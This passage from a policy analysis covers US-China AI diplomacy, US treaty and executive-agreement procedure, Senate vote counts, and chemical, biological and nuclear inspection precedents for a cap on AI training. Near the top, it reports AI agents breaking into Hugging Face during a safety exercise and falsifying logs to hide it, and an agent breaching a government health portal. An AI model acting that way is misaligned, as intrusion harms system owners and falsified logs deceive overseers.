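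The arrangement is a political commitment to talk and to build something. Berkowitz says it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Triolo suggested to VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. There are precedents for AI agents breaking into systems. Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the intrusion. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

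Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is most useful for accidents, because the affected country may not be able to tell an accident from an attack, and an early call could stop it from retaliating. The channel is much less useful for deliberate attacks, since a government that ordered one has little reason to report it. Triolo adds that whether the channel survives a crisis depends on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

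Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. In his view, both sides are reluctant to make concessions because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Bessent's speech and the understanding in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which quotes from his prepared remarks. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the need for new kinds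 of risk management would grow as the technology advanced.

This is the most cooperative statement on frontier AI that a senior official of Trump's second administration has made. It covers not only a hotline but also model testing, which is where a common standard would begin. But exchanging best practices doesn't oblige either country to adopt them. Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

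The presidents met again the following week in Shenzhen, around the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. VOA reported that Trump told the summit AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that "we have to watch it". In a television interview after the meeting, Bessent disclosed the unwritten understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions.

Even the scope of that understanding is uncertain. VOA's report of the interview describes it as covering military decisions made with AI in general. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* describes it as covering important military decisions, which machines may not take autonomously. The difference matters for modern air defences, which may have seconds to respond. A rule that requires a human in every decision would affect them, while a rule about important decisions might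 not. The understanding has no text defining which decisions must stay with people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, unless governments define them, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima understanding of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But two presidents openly affirmed the Lima understanding, while the Shenzhen one rests on a single official's word. Both restrict how governments use AI but not the training of new models. In the same interview, Bessent said that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models and that America's best defence is to keep its laboratories at the frontier. He also defended restrictions on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. He saw no contradiction between these positions and an understanding with Beijing, and there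 may be none as long as the understanding does not slow anyone's AI development.

### Does Washington reject all limits, or only the UN's?

These acts could mean that the Trump administration rejects all international limits on AI, or that it rejects the UN's authority but accepts narrow arrangements with individual countries, especially China.

| Date | Act | Kind | Which reading it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
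| February 2025 | Paris statement | Refusal of a political commitment | Rejects all limits |
| September 2025 | Kratsios at the Security Council | Refusal | Both |
| December 2025 onwards | Pax Silica | Political commitment, multilateral | Neither |
| February 2026 | Military AI declaration, A Coruña | Refusal of a political commitment | Rejects all limits |
| February 2026 | Vote on the UN scientific panel | Refusal of an advisory body | Rejects UN authority |
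| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Political commitment, multilateral | Neither |
| September 2026 | Trump and Kratsios at the UN | Refusal | Both |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment, bilateral | Rejects UN authority |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | Political commitment, bilateral and unwritten | Rejects UN authority |

The second reading is more popular among people who hope for a deal, and it explains the autumn of 2026 well. A government that wanted nothing to do with AI risk would not have sent its Treasury secretary to set up a channel for AI accidents. But the reading explains Paris and A Coruña less well. The United States refused both texts, though neither was binding and neither meeting belonged to the UN. The reading also predicts that the United States would avoid multilateral texts, yet the administration endorsed one in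 Delhi and wrote another for Pax Silica.

The first reading explains Paris and A Coruña better. It fits Shenzhen less well, because a promise to keep humans in military decisions is a limit, though a soft one. But no act in the table contradicts the reading if it covers only limits on what American companies may develop. The hotline concerns accidents, the testing exchange information, and the military understanding armies. Of the six constraints a treaty might impose, from a hotline up to a ban, the administration has accepted the weakest and agreed to talk about the next.

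The administration is better described as judging an arrangement by its effect on American developers, and much less by how many countries take part. It joins arrangements that promote AI or help manage accidents, whether they have two parties or dozens. It rejects those that treat AI mainly as a danger to restrain, even when they are voluntary. Kratsios's remark that sovereign countries should avoid "purely symbolic" efforts fits this pattern only partly, because the New Delhi declaration was itself highly symbolic.

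None of these acts shows how Washington would respond to a verified limit that bound China equally, because neither government has publicly offered one. Kratsios's remark that there is no reason to pause suggests it would refuse. But he based that remark on his judgement that American safety measures were working, and a serious accident could change that judgement, though it would not change an objection to the UN.

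Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the US-hosted G20 summit in Miami in December. A written text of the Shenzhen understanding, or an agreed definition of an incident, would be a firmer commitment than anything the two have reached so far. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to put AI at the centre of the agenda. Washington will therefore soon have to decide again whether to sign a multilateral text about AI's risks written by others.

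## The legal routes by which the United States binds itself

The United States has three main ways to make a binding international agreement. The president can seek the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to a treaty, ask both houses of Congress to pass a law, or act alone. All three bind the country equally under international law. A limit on which AI models private companies may train would need an act of Congress whichever route the president chose.

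### The Article II treaty

The best-known route is the treaty process under Article II of the Constitution. The president's officials negotiate and sign a treaty. The president then sends it to the Senate with a letter explaining it, sometimes years later, in a step called transmittal. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee studies the treaty and decides whether to send it to the full Senate. Senators then vote on a resolution that requires the agreement of "two-thirds of the Senators present", according to the standard wording in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The House of Representatives has no vote. If the resolution passes, the president may ratify the treaty but does not have to.

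The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). In 1795 the Senate consented to the Jay Treaty with Britain on condition that an article restricting American trade with the British West Indies be suspended, and Britain agreed. Senators could attach a similar condition to an AI agreement, such as an exemption for military data centres. That would change what the United States owed the other parties, so they, including China, would have to accept it too.

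Custom reserves some subjects largely for treaties. They include alliances, extradition, human rights, tax, final settlements of borders and, most relevant here, arms control.

### Executive agreements

Most American agreements never go through this process. By the estimates Mulligan cites, more than 90% are executive agreements.

Congress authorises a congressional-executive agreement by passing an ordinary law. It can do so in advance, as it did in 1792 when it let the postmaster general arrange mail exchanges with foreign post offices, and in 2018 when it authorised agreements on sharing electronic data. It can also approve a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) counted hundreds of congressional-executive agreements a year and found that they account for the vast majority of multilateral agreements. An agreement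 therefore doesn't have to be an Article II treaty just because it has many parties.

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments. Presidents have used such agreements to settle Americans' financial claims against other countries and, in 1973, to end American participation in the Vietnam War. Congress's objections may not matter if the Constitution clearly gives the relevant power to the president alone. Otherwise, courts are more likely to uphold an agreement if Congress has approved it or stayed silent, and it is unclear whether they would uphold one that Congress opposed.

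A treaty can also authorise later executive agreements. Under treaties with Mexico, a joint commission makes decisions about the border and shared rivers, and the American government can approve each one without a new treaty. An AI treaty could likewise let the president accept each revised training threshold without another Senate vote, though a regulator would still need power under domestic law to apply it.

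### When an agreement needs a law

A self-executing treaty provision becomes federal law as soon as the treaty takes effect, and courts can apply it directly. Other provisions are not enforceable domestic law until Congress passes implementing legislation, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

Lower courts have said or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, raise taxes or create crimes, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. The Scher draft would involve at least two of the three, since it calls for penalties for illegal training runs and money for a regulator. So even if the Senate consented unanimously, a company that trained a model above the limit before Congress passed a law to enforce the treaty would probably not be breaking US law.

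The United States would still be bound internationally, so it would be in breach if the treaty took effect before Congress passed the law. A careful president would therefore delay ratification until the law was ready. Whether Congress has a duty to pass such a law has been disputed since the Jay Treaty, and no court has settled the question. Alexander Hamilton argued that the House was obliged to fund that treaty, while James Madison, then a member of the House, argued that representatives had to use their own judgement.

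Congress's power to pass such a law is less in doubt. In *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress may carry out a valid treaty even on matters that the Constitution would otherwise leave to the states. AI companies sell across state lines, so Congress could probably regulate them under its power over interstate commerce even without a treaty. Neither power would allow a research ban that violated the First Amendment, because treaties, like statutes, rank below the Constitution.

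### What the president must tell Congress

Presidents who make international agreements alone must still report them to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days of their taking effect. Congress tightened the rules from September 2023, and the department must now report new agreements every month, with their texts and a detailed account of the legal authority for each, and publish most of them within 120 days. It must put oral agreements in writing so that they can be reported too.

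The newer rules also cover non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy. The September 2026 arrangement with China on an AI dialogue and incident channel seems likely to qualify. It is less clear whether the rules cover the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, because they exempt non-binding documents that rest on the powers of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Congress may therefore have no right to a written version of the broadest promise on AI that Trump and Xi have made, even though the reporting rules exist largely to ensure that Congress receives such promises in writing.

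### The votes from January 2027

With all 100 senators present, 67 must consent to a treaty and 34 can block it. Absences can lower both numbers. If four senators are absent, 64 can approve the treaty and 33 can block it.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44 from January 2027, CBS News (2026) reported after the Alaska result. Democrats will also control the House, according to projections in CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in the House. In the Senate, a minority can block it with a filibuster, which means refusing to end debate, and ending debate takes 60 votes.

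| What the Senate votes on | Votes needed, all present | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree | Senators who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 | 11 | 34 |
| Law, with the filibuster | 60 | 4 | 41 |
| Law, without the filibuster | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 0 | 51, or 50 if the vice president does not break the tie |
| Law over a president's veto | 67, plus two-thirds of the House | 11 | 34 |

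Saying that a congressional-executive agreement passes by ordinary majorities is therefore misleading in practice. It needs seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, not the sixteen fewer that a simple majority would imply. Those seven could still be decisive, since finding four Republicans is much easier than finding eleven, who would make up a quarter of the party's senators.

The table assumes that Democrats lead the effort. If Trump negotiated a treaty and all 44 Republicans supported it, he would need 23 Democrats. Neither party could approve a treaty alone and either could stop one. (Treaties can face a filibuster too, but 67 supporters have more than enough votes to end it.)

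Democrats could abolish the filibuster for legislation by a simple majority. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they are divided over whether to reform it. Chuck Schumer, who kept his post as the party's Senate leader on 1 December, has not committed either way, according to *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026). A smaller proposal from Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Steve Daines would let bipartisan bills pass by a simple majority. That could help an AI agreement with a few Republican backers, but the proposal itself needs 67 votes. Congress has also used "fast-track" laws to guarantee some trade agreements a vote without a filibuster. It could do the same for AI agreements, but such a law would first need 60 votes in the Senate.

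Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. The veto would rarely threaten an agreement he had negotiated himself, but it gives him great power over laws that Congress might pass to prepare for one, such as a law requiring AI companies to report accidents. Congress also cannot negotiate a treaty on its own, and even if 67 senators are willing to approve one, they cannot vote until a president sends them the text.

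### Why signed treaties stall

Senate vote counts do not show how long treaties wait before a vote. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), collected 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that were subject to Senate advice and consent from 1967 onwards. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average. About a quarter of the signed treaties were never ratified, which implies that more than 50 were sent to the Senate but not ratified, in addition to the 32 that no president had sent.

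Individual treaties vary widely around the averages. One waited 43 years for a president to send it to the Senate. In 2003, the Senate consented to the entry of new NATO members within two months of signature. Four years would be a long time for an AI agreement, because the models its drafters had in mind would be obsolete before it took effect, but the procedure doesn't require a delay that long.

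Kelley and Pevehouse attribute much of the delay to the other things politicians could do with their time. Senate floor time and a president's political capital are limited, and a treaty uses up both while winning few votes at the next election. "Treaties don't have a constituency," a State Department official told them. Because floor time is limited, a few opponents can stall a treaty by threatening a long debate, even when more than two-thirds of senators would vote for it.

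If that is right, presidents would be expected to neglect treaties when they are politically strongest, because they can then pass domestic laws they care about more. The data are consistent with this: presidents whose party held a majority in Congress sent about 16% of waiting treaties to the Senate in a given year, compared with about 20% for presidents without one. This unadjusted gap is small and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect is clear in a model that accounts for the president's popularity, the type of treaty and senators' ideology. Popular presidents also took longer to send treaties.

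The next stage shows a similar pattern. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when domestic lawmaking slows down, and 4.2 in years with no national election. Treaties that needed implementing legislation took about 40% longer, and the delay grew with the number of seats the president's party held. Kelley and Pevehouse calculate that the 40% adds six years for the median treaty, but that figure is for a human rights treaty under a Republican president. Human rights treaties are by far the slowest kind, so the percentage is a better guide.

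An older explanation is that a blocking minority in the Senate stops treaties. That fits cases like the disability convention, which the Senate voted down in December 2012. It fits the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals less well. Foreign Relations chairs from both parties supported that treaty and the committee approved it, but the full Senate never did.

Kelley and Pevehouse confirm with their own data that ideology also explains part of the pattern. When the committee chair was one standard deviation more conservative, the Senate stage took almost 40% longer. Presidents also waited longer to send treaties to the Senate when the chair or the most extreme conservative senator was further to the right. Kelley and Pevehouse present their theory as an addition to the other two, which seems right. Opponents who could never gather the 34 votes to defeat a treaty still matter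 because floor time is scarce, and those opponents have more often been conservative.

Most of the 352 treaties were obscure, whereas a cap on AI training would be front-page news and would threaten some of the most valuable companies in the world. The number of firm opponents would therefore probably matter more than it did for the typical treaty in the data. The finding about implementing legislation applies directly, because the cap could not work without such legislation. Trump will have few chances to pass domestic laws through a Democratic Congress in 2027 and 2028. By the logic of opportunity costs, that leaves more room for treaties, but it gives him no reason to want one that limits American AI.

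### Which route fits which limit

The president alone can commit the United States to an incident channel. The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. Trump could make the September arrangement with China binding the same way, as long as it only committed the two governments to tell each other what they knew. He could probably also agree on his own to common testing methods that were voluntary for companies.

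Mandatory reporting is a borderline case. A president needs statutory authority to make companies hand over information, but an existing statute may provide it. In 2023 Biden issued an order that used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require reports on very large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some lawyers think a president may conclude an agreement without specific approval if existing law already allows the government to carry it out and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration relied partly on this reasoning for an agreement against counterfeit goods. Critics reply that authority to act domestically does not include authority to make international commitments on the same subject. A president could make a reporting agreement quickly on this basis, but it could be challenged in court over its use of the 1950 law, and the next president could abandon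 it.

Licensing, compute limits and a ban on superintelligence would all require Congress to act. The president has no general power to forbid a private company to train a model and punish it for disobeying, and an executive agreement could not create that power. Compulsory testing would also require Congress to act if failing a test is to block a model's release.

A compute limit would face a further restriction if it covered military data centres, as the Scher draft does. A provision of the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act generally bars the government from agreeing to limit American forces or armaments "in a military significant manner" except through a treaty or a law. Nobody has decided whether a cluster of AI chips counts as an armament. If it does, the president could not agree to the limit alone. Congress used the legislative route in 1972, when it approved a five-year interim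 limit on Soviet and American strategic missiles.

The Senate has taken a stricter view. When it approved treaties on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and on chemical weapons in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as Article II treaties. The State Department's criteria for choosing a route also lean towards a treaty for a compute cap. They include whether an agreement commits the whole nation, is meant to affect state laws or needs new legislation. They also include Congress's preference, though, and US practice in similar cases, which supports either route because a cap would be partly arms control and partly industry regulation.

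A compute cap would be easier to pass as a congressional-executive agreement than as a treaty. A treaty would need the votes of 67 senators and then a statute to implement it, which would require a majority of the House and, while the filibuster lasts, 60 senators. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress could approve and implement the cap in one law, which would need the same votes as the implementing statute but not the 67 senators.

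### Are the routes interchangeable?

Hathaway would give up the Article II treaty for all but a handful of agreements. She argues that the two-thirds rule grew out of regional bargaining among the founders, including the concerns of slaveholding states, and serves little purpose now. Almost no other country makes international law this way, and most use the same procedure as for domestic law. She also finds no sensible principle behind which subjects are handled by treaty and which by ordinary law. Congress approves most free trade agreements by ordinary law, while investment agreements use either route.

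She thinks the statutory route is also better in itself. It includes the House, gives a small minority less power to block agreements, and rarely requires a separate implementing law later. She adds that it can make commitments more reliable, partly because Congress can write stricter rules on withdrawal. Her argument covers only agreements that Congress approves after seeing the finished text, so a law telling the president to negotiate some limit on AI would not be enough.

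The constitutional objection is that the framers would hardly have written a demanding procedure for treaties if a president could pick an easier one. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, argued in 1995 that the Treaty Clause is the only way for Congress to approve significant international agreements. John Yoo, another legal scholar, argued more narrowly in 2001 that Congress may approve agreements on subjects within its own legislative powers, such as foreign commerce, but that alliances, human rights and arms control require a treaty. Most scholars accept the two routes as broadly interchangeable. Hathaway notes that even Louis Henkin, who was among them, warned that doubts might arise over a major disarmament agreement.

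Yoo's distinction would divide an AI agreement into two parts. Congress could limit private training runs without any international agreement, so approving an international promise to limit them looks like a use of powers it already has. Limits on the Pentagon's data centres look much more like arms control. Negotiators could put the two kinds of limits in separate instruments, though China might see little value in a cap on American companies that left the American military free to train any model.

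Courts are unlikely to decide which route an agreement must take. In 2001 a federal appeals court heard a claim that NAFTA should have gone through the Senate as a treaty, and held that the choice was a political question for the elected branches. A company prosecuted for exceeding a cap on AI training would have a better claim to be heard, but it would be challenging a statute that Congress could probably have passed without an international agreement.

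The objection will therefore matter most in the Senate, where it has supporters. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) lists 23 co-sponsors, all Republicans, for a bill to require the Senate's advice and consent before the country joins any climate agreement. A president who took an AI agreement through Congress as an ordinary law would still need at least four Republican votes in the new Senate, and would be seeking them while bypassing the treaty procedure, which lets 34 senators block an agreement.

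## Foreign inspection of American companies

Even if 67 senators supported a strict limit on frontier AI, the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into private data centres, and perhaps company research offices. It has faced similar demands over three other technologies. The Senate agreed to inspections of chemical plants in 1997, the government refused visits to biological sites in 2001, and the Senate accepted nuclear inspections in 2004 on terms that let the United States turn inspectors away.

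### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also covers private industry because many weapons ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, senators dropped five other conditions that would have prevented ratification.

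The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) had the support of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members had more than 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, and of the main associations of drug and biotechnology companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Fred Webber, the chemical association's president, told senators that his industry had at first shared many of the opponents' worries. It had then helped to write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly, according to the federation's *Industry, business support CWC*. The companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. In a letter quoted in the federation's *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that this could cost hundreds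 of millions of dollars in overseas sales.

Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention feared warrantless searches, lost business secrets and new paperwork for as many as 8,000 companies (National Center for Public Policy Research, *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). But the treaty directly affected just over 300, according to testimony from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress (Brock, *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, 2000).

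Each year companies report where they handle listed chemicals and in what quantities. In a routine inspection, an international team checks the report and looks for undeclared chemicals that have little use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. The visit lasts up to four days at plants with the riskier ingredients and one day at plants with common ones. A challenge inspection follows an accusation from another country and can take place at any site, declared or not. No challenge inspection had taken place by September 2000.

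The U.S. Senate (1997) attached several conditions that protect companies. No sample may leave the country for analysis. If an owner refuses entry, officials must get a warrant. If an inspector leaks a business secret and the inspecting organisation does not waive that person's legal immunity, the United States must withhold half its annual contribution. Another condition cites the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance and requires briefings at least quarterly.

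In 1998 Congress passed the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an owner may withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and inspectors may not look at research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Refusing a challenge inspection would probably put the United States in breach, because the convention lets a country shield sensitive equipment but gives it no right to refuse such an inspection. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticised Congress in the treaty's early days for its handling of the verification provisions.

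International inspectors first entered an American company's plant under the Chemical Weapons Convention in May 2000, three years after the United States ratified it. The first seven companies inspected told Brock's office that they had kept their secrets, mostly by simple means. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals to a storeroom, another covered the labels on its pipes, and a third set every control-room screen to show harmless information. The companies reported no bad publicity and put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000, figures the auditors could not check.

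The companies had a lot of help from the federal government. Officials escorted the inspectors at all times, and an FBI official was on site for counterintelligence. That September, Roger Majak of the Commerce Department told a U.S. House hearing that inspectors sometimes asked for more than the treaty allowed. His officials helped companies resist these requests, for instance by offering records of what flowed through a pipe instead of access to the pipe.

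### Biological sites

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but contains no means of verification. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. Their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise draft in March 2001. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes the draft in detail.

Every year countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some other sites. A new organisation could have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide, at least half of them to declared sites that it picked at random. For a random visit, the host would have had 14 days' notice, no more than four people would have come, and only the host would have operated the cameras. Factories that made drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt for at least the first few years.

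If one country accused another of a violation at a particular site, a majority of a 51-member council could have ordered an investigation. Up to 25 investigators would then have gained access within 108 hours of the notification. The host country would still have had "the right to make the final decision" on how much they saw, and could have refused to let them take samples.

The drug industry was willing to accept some inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (August 2000), set out the common ground between drug companies and a group of arms control scientists. Both supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, and both wanted each site's managers, not the government, to decide what inspectors could see. But the companies opposed visits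 to sites that nobody had accused of a violation, because they thought the risk to their secrets and reputations outweighed any benefit. They also doubted that an announced visit would catch anyone. Industry officials told Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, that a plant could quickly flush its systems with bleach.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft "even with changes". His speech, which appears in full in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), argues roughly as follows:

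1. Inspections work when there is a fairly complete list of sites to inspect. Ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands.
2. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of an almost random list, and mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.
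3. Stronger inspections would not help. Even the most intrusive ones physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information.
4. The visits would still expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. An inspector could infer a company's market or methods from something as ordinary as the capacity of its plant.
5. The risks therefore outweighed the benefits, and no redrafting could change that.

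Mahley added that parts of the text would prevent ratification under American constitutional requirements. He also objected to other countries' demands that the protocol end export controls.

The third step matters most, because without it the obvious response to weak inspections would be to strengthen them. Mahley reported the conclusion of a government analysis but gave little of the evidence. Practical evidence was also scarce. Congress had ordered trial inspections at biological sites, but in September 2000 Majak's department was still looking for a company to host one. It had nearly secured a site when the owner sold it, and the new owner was less willing. CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, later worked with industry scientists who believed that inspectors could monitor the ban effectively without exposing trade or defence secrets. The scientists planned trials to test this.

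The United States was also partly responsible for the weakness it complained of, because it had opposed random visits and insisted on a council vote before any investigation. Mahley admitted that some of the protections it needed for ratification could in theory help a cheater, but said that the United States did not abuse them and that abuse by others would be obvious.

The United States was the only country at the talks to oppose the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) protocol, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Some specialists thought the protocol worthwhile despite its flaws. In *The Composite Protocol Text*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) expected it to build confidence over time, a lower standard than catching a determined cheat.

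It is hard to tell how much the refusal depended on who was president. Colin Powell, George W. Bush's secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons for Clinton, replied that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Clinton's officials had opposed random visits as late as September 2000, so they would have had to give up that position to accept Tóth's text.

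Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have since tried again to strengthen it, through a working group that began work in 2023. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out the group's mandate. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can still block the result. In 2025, Trump also promised to use AI to enforce the convention.

### Nuclear sites

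The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. The United States, as a recognised nuclear power, has no duty to accept these inspections. President Johnson offered in 1967 to accept them at civilian sites anyway, to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage.

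Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq, some of it close to sites its inspectors visited. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that each country concludes separately. Countries that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors at short notice, even to undeclared places. The United States signed its version in 1998, and the Senate consented to ratification in March 2004.

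The American version contains a national security exclusion. The government can omit from its declaration any activity "with direct national security significance" and any related place or information. It can also refuse inspectors' requests to visit a site for the same reason. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. A Pentagon official told senators that the United States could keep inspectors out "anytime, anyplace", according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*.

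The government can also let inspectors in but control what they see, an arrangement called managed access. Every country with an Additional Protocol may do this to protect trade secrets. The United States may also do it to protect national security, and told the agency it would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

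These terms left inspectors with little to do. The United States had requested every IAEA inspection on its territory since 1993, and the administration told the committee that an inspection under the new protocol was very unlikely. The agency would have found little anyway, because the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons. Officials defended the protocol mainly as a way to persuade other countries to accept it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol* reports that ratification still took more than four years after the Senate vote.

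### Why the outcomes differed

| | Chemical convention, 1997 | Biological protocol, 2001 | Additional Protocol, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | In favour, after helping to write the rules | Drug companies against random visits | Little at stake, since inspections were unlikely |
| Trade secrets | Escorts, covered equipment, samples kept in the country | Host decides what inspectors see, which Washington thought insufficient | Managed access |
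| Confidence in catching cheats | Low | Very low | Mattered abroad, not in the United States |
| Right to refuse inspectors | Under American law but not the treaty | No outright refusal, but the host could limit access | In the agreement, at sole American discretion |

Industry support best fits the pattern but cannot fully explain it. The US government rejected Tóth's draft even though the draft initially exempted drug factories and the companies accepted investigations. Confidence in detecting cheating was also low in 1997, but the Senate still consented.

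How much the United States stood to lose probably matters more. By 1997 it was already destroying its chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so the convention mostly restricted other countries. The Additional Protocol let it keep its nuclear weapons and its secrets. The biological protocol would have opened to inspectors a biodefence programme that, by Mahley's estimate, accounted for more than half of the world's biodefence spending. Three cases cannot prove this explanation, and the nuclear treaties with Moscow worked differently, because each side limited weapons it wanted to keep and inspected the other's. But if the explanation is right, the United States is less likely to accept a cap on frontier AI, which would restrict something it is doing, wants to continue and believes it does best.

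### Inspectors at an AI company

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are among an American AI company's most valuable assets. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Theft by a rival government would harm national security as well as the company.

OpenAI has less reason to support inspections than the chemical industry had, because chemical companies helped to ban products that they hardly sold. One of the Senate's conditions on the chemical convention requires the president to certify every year that restrictions on the most dangerous chemicals do not significantly harm legitimate business. No president could honestly certify that about a cap that stopped OpenAI from training its next model. An AI agreement could copy the convention's trade restrictions, so that companies from countries outside it lost customers, but this would give OpenAI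 enough reason to support the agreement only if it would lose more from those lost sales abroad than from giving up future models.

Whether the company could protect its secrets depends on what the inspectors need to check. They do not need the weights to count chips, read power meters and look at network cables in Texas, so the company could encrypt the weights, blank its screens and escort the visitors, much as the chemical companies did. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also requires developers to hand over the code for medium-sized training runs, and inspectors could not review that code if the company concealed it.

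Biology offers the closer comparison for model weights, because a bacterial strain is also small and easy to copy. A note printed with the paper by Klotz and colleagues cites a warning in a 1999 congressional bill that the loss of a single strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. The rule that samples must stay in the country would not protect weights, because a thief could send a copy abroad over a network. The Senate's financial penalty would not be much of a deterrent either. The 1997 conditions capped the annual American contribution at $25 million before inflation, so withholding half would cost the inspecting organisation at most $12.5 million.

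The inspectors' nationality would also be a problem. The United States has used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to keep Cuban and Iranian inspectors out of American plants. It could not exclude Chinese inspectors under the Scher draft, which requires them to approve medium-sized training runs in person.

Mahley's objection about detecting cheating applies much more to some AI limits than to others. Large data centres, like chemical factories, are few and hard to disguise. Small clusters and research offices are more like biological laboratories, which are numerous and easier to hide. A limit on only the largest sites would avoid much of his objection, but the objection would apply to a register of every cluster above 16 H100 chips or a ban on certain research. Technical checks that reveal less to inspectors could help protect secrets, but they would not produce a complete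 list of sites.

The exemptions that made nuclear inspections acceptable would seriously weaken inspections under a cap on AI. The IAEA could tolerate the American exclusion for national security activities because the United States had not promised to give up nuclear weapons. Under a cap on AI, the United States would have promised to limit the activity it wanted to hide. China would demand the same exclusion, and either government could then shield a forbidden training run from inspection by giving the company a military contract. A narrower exemption could let inspectors count the chips in military computers without learning what the computers were used for, which would limit the size of a secret project but not rule one out.

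### Search warrants

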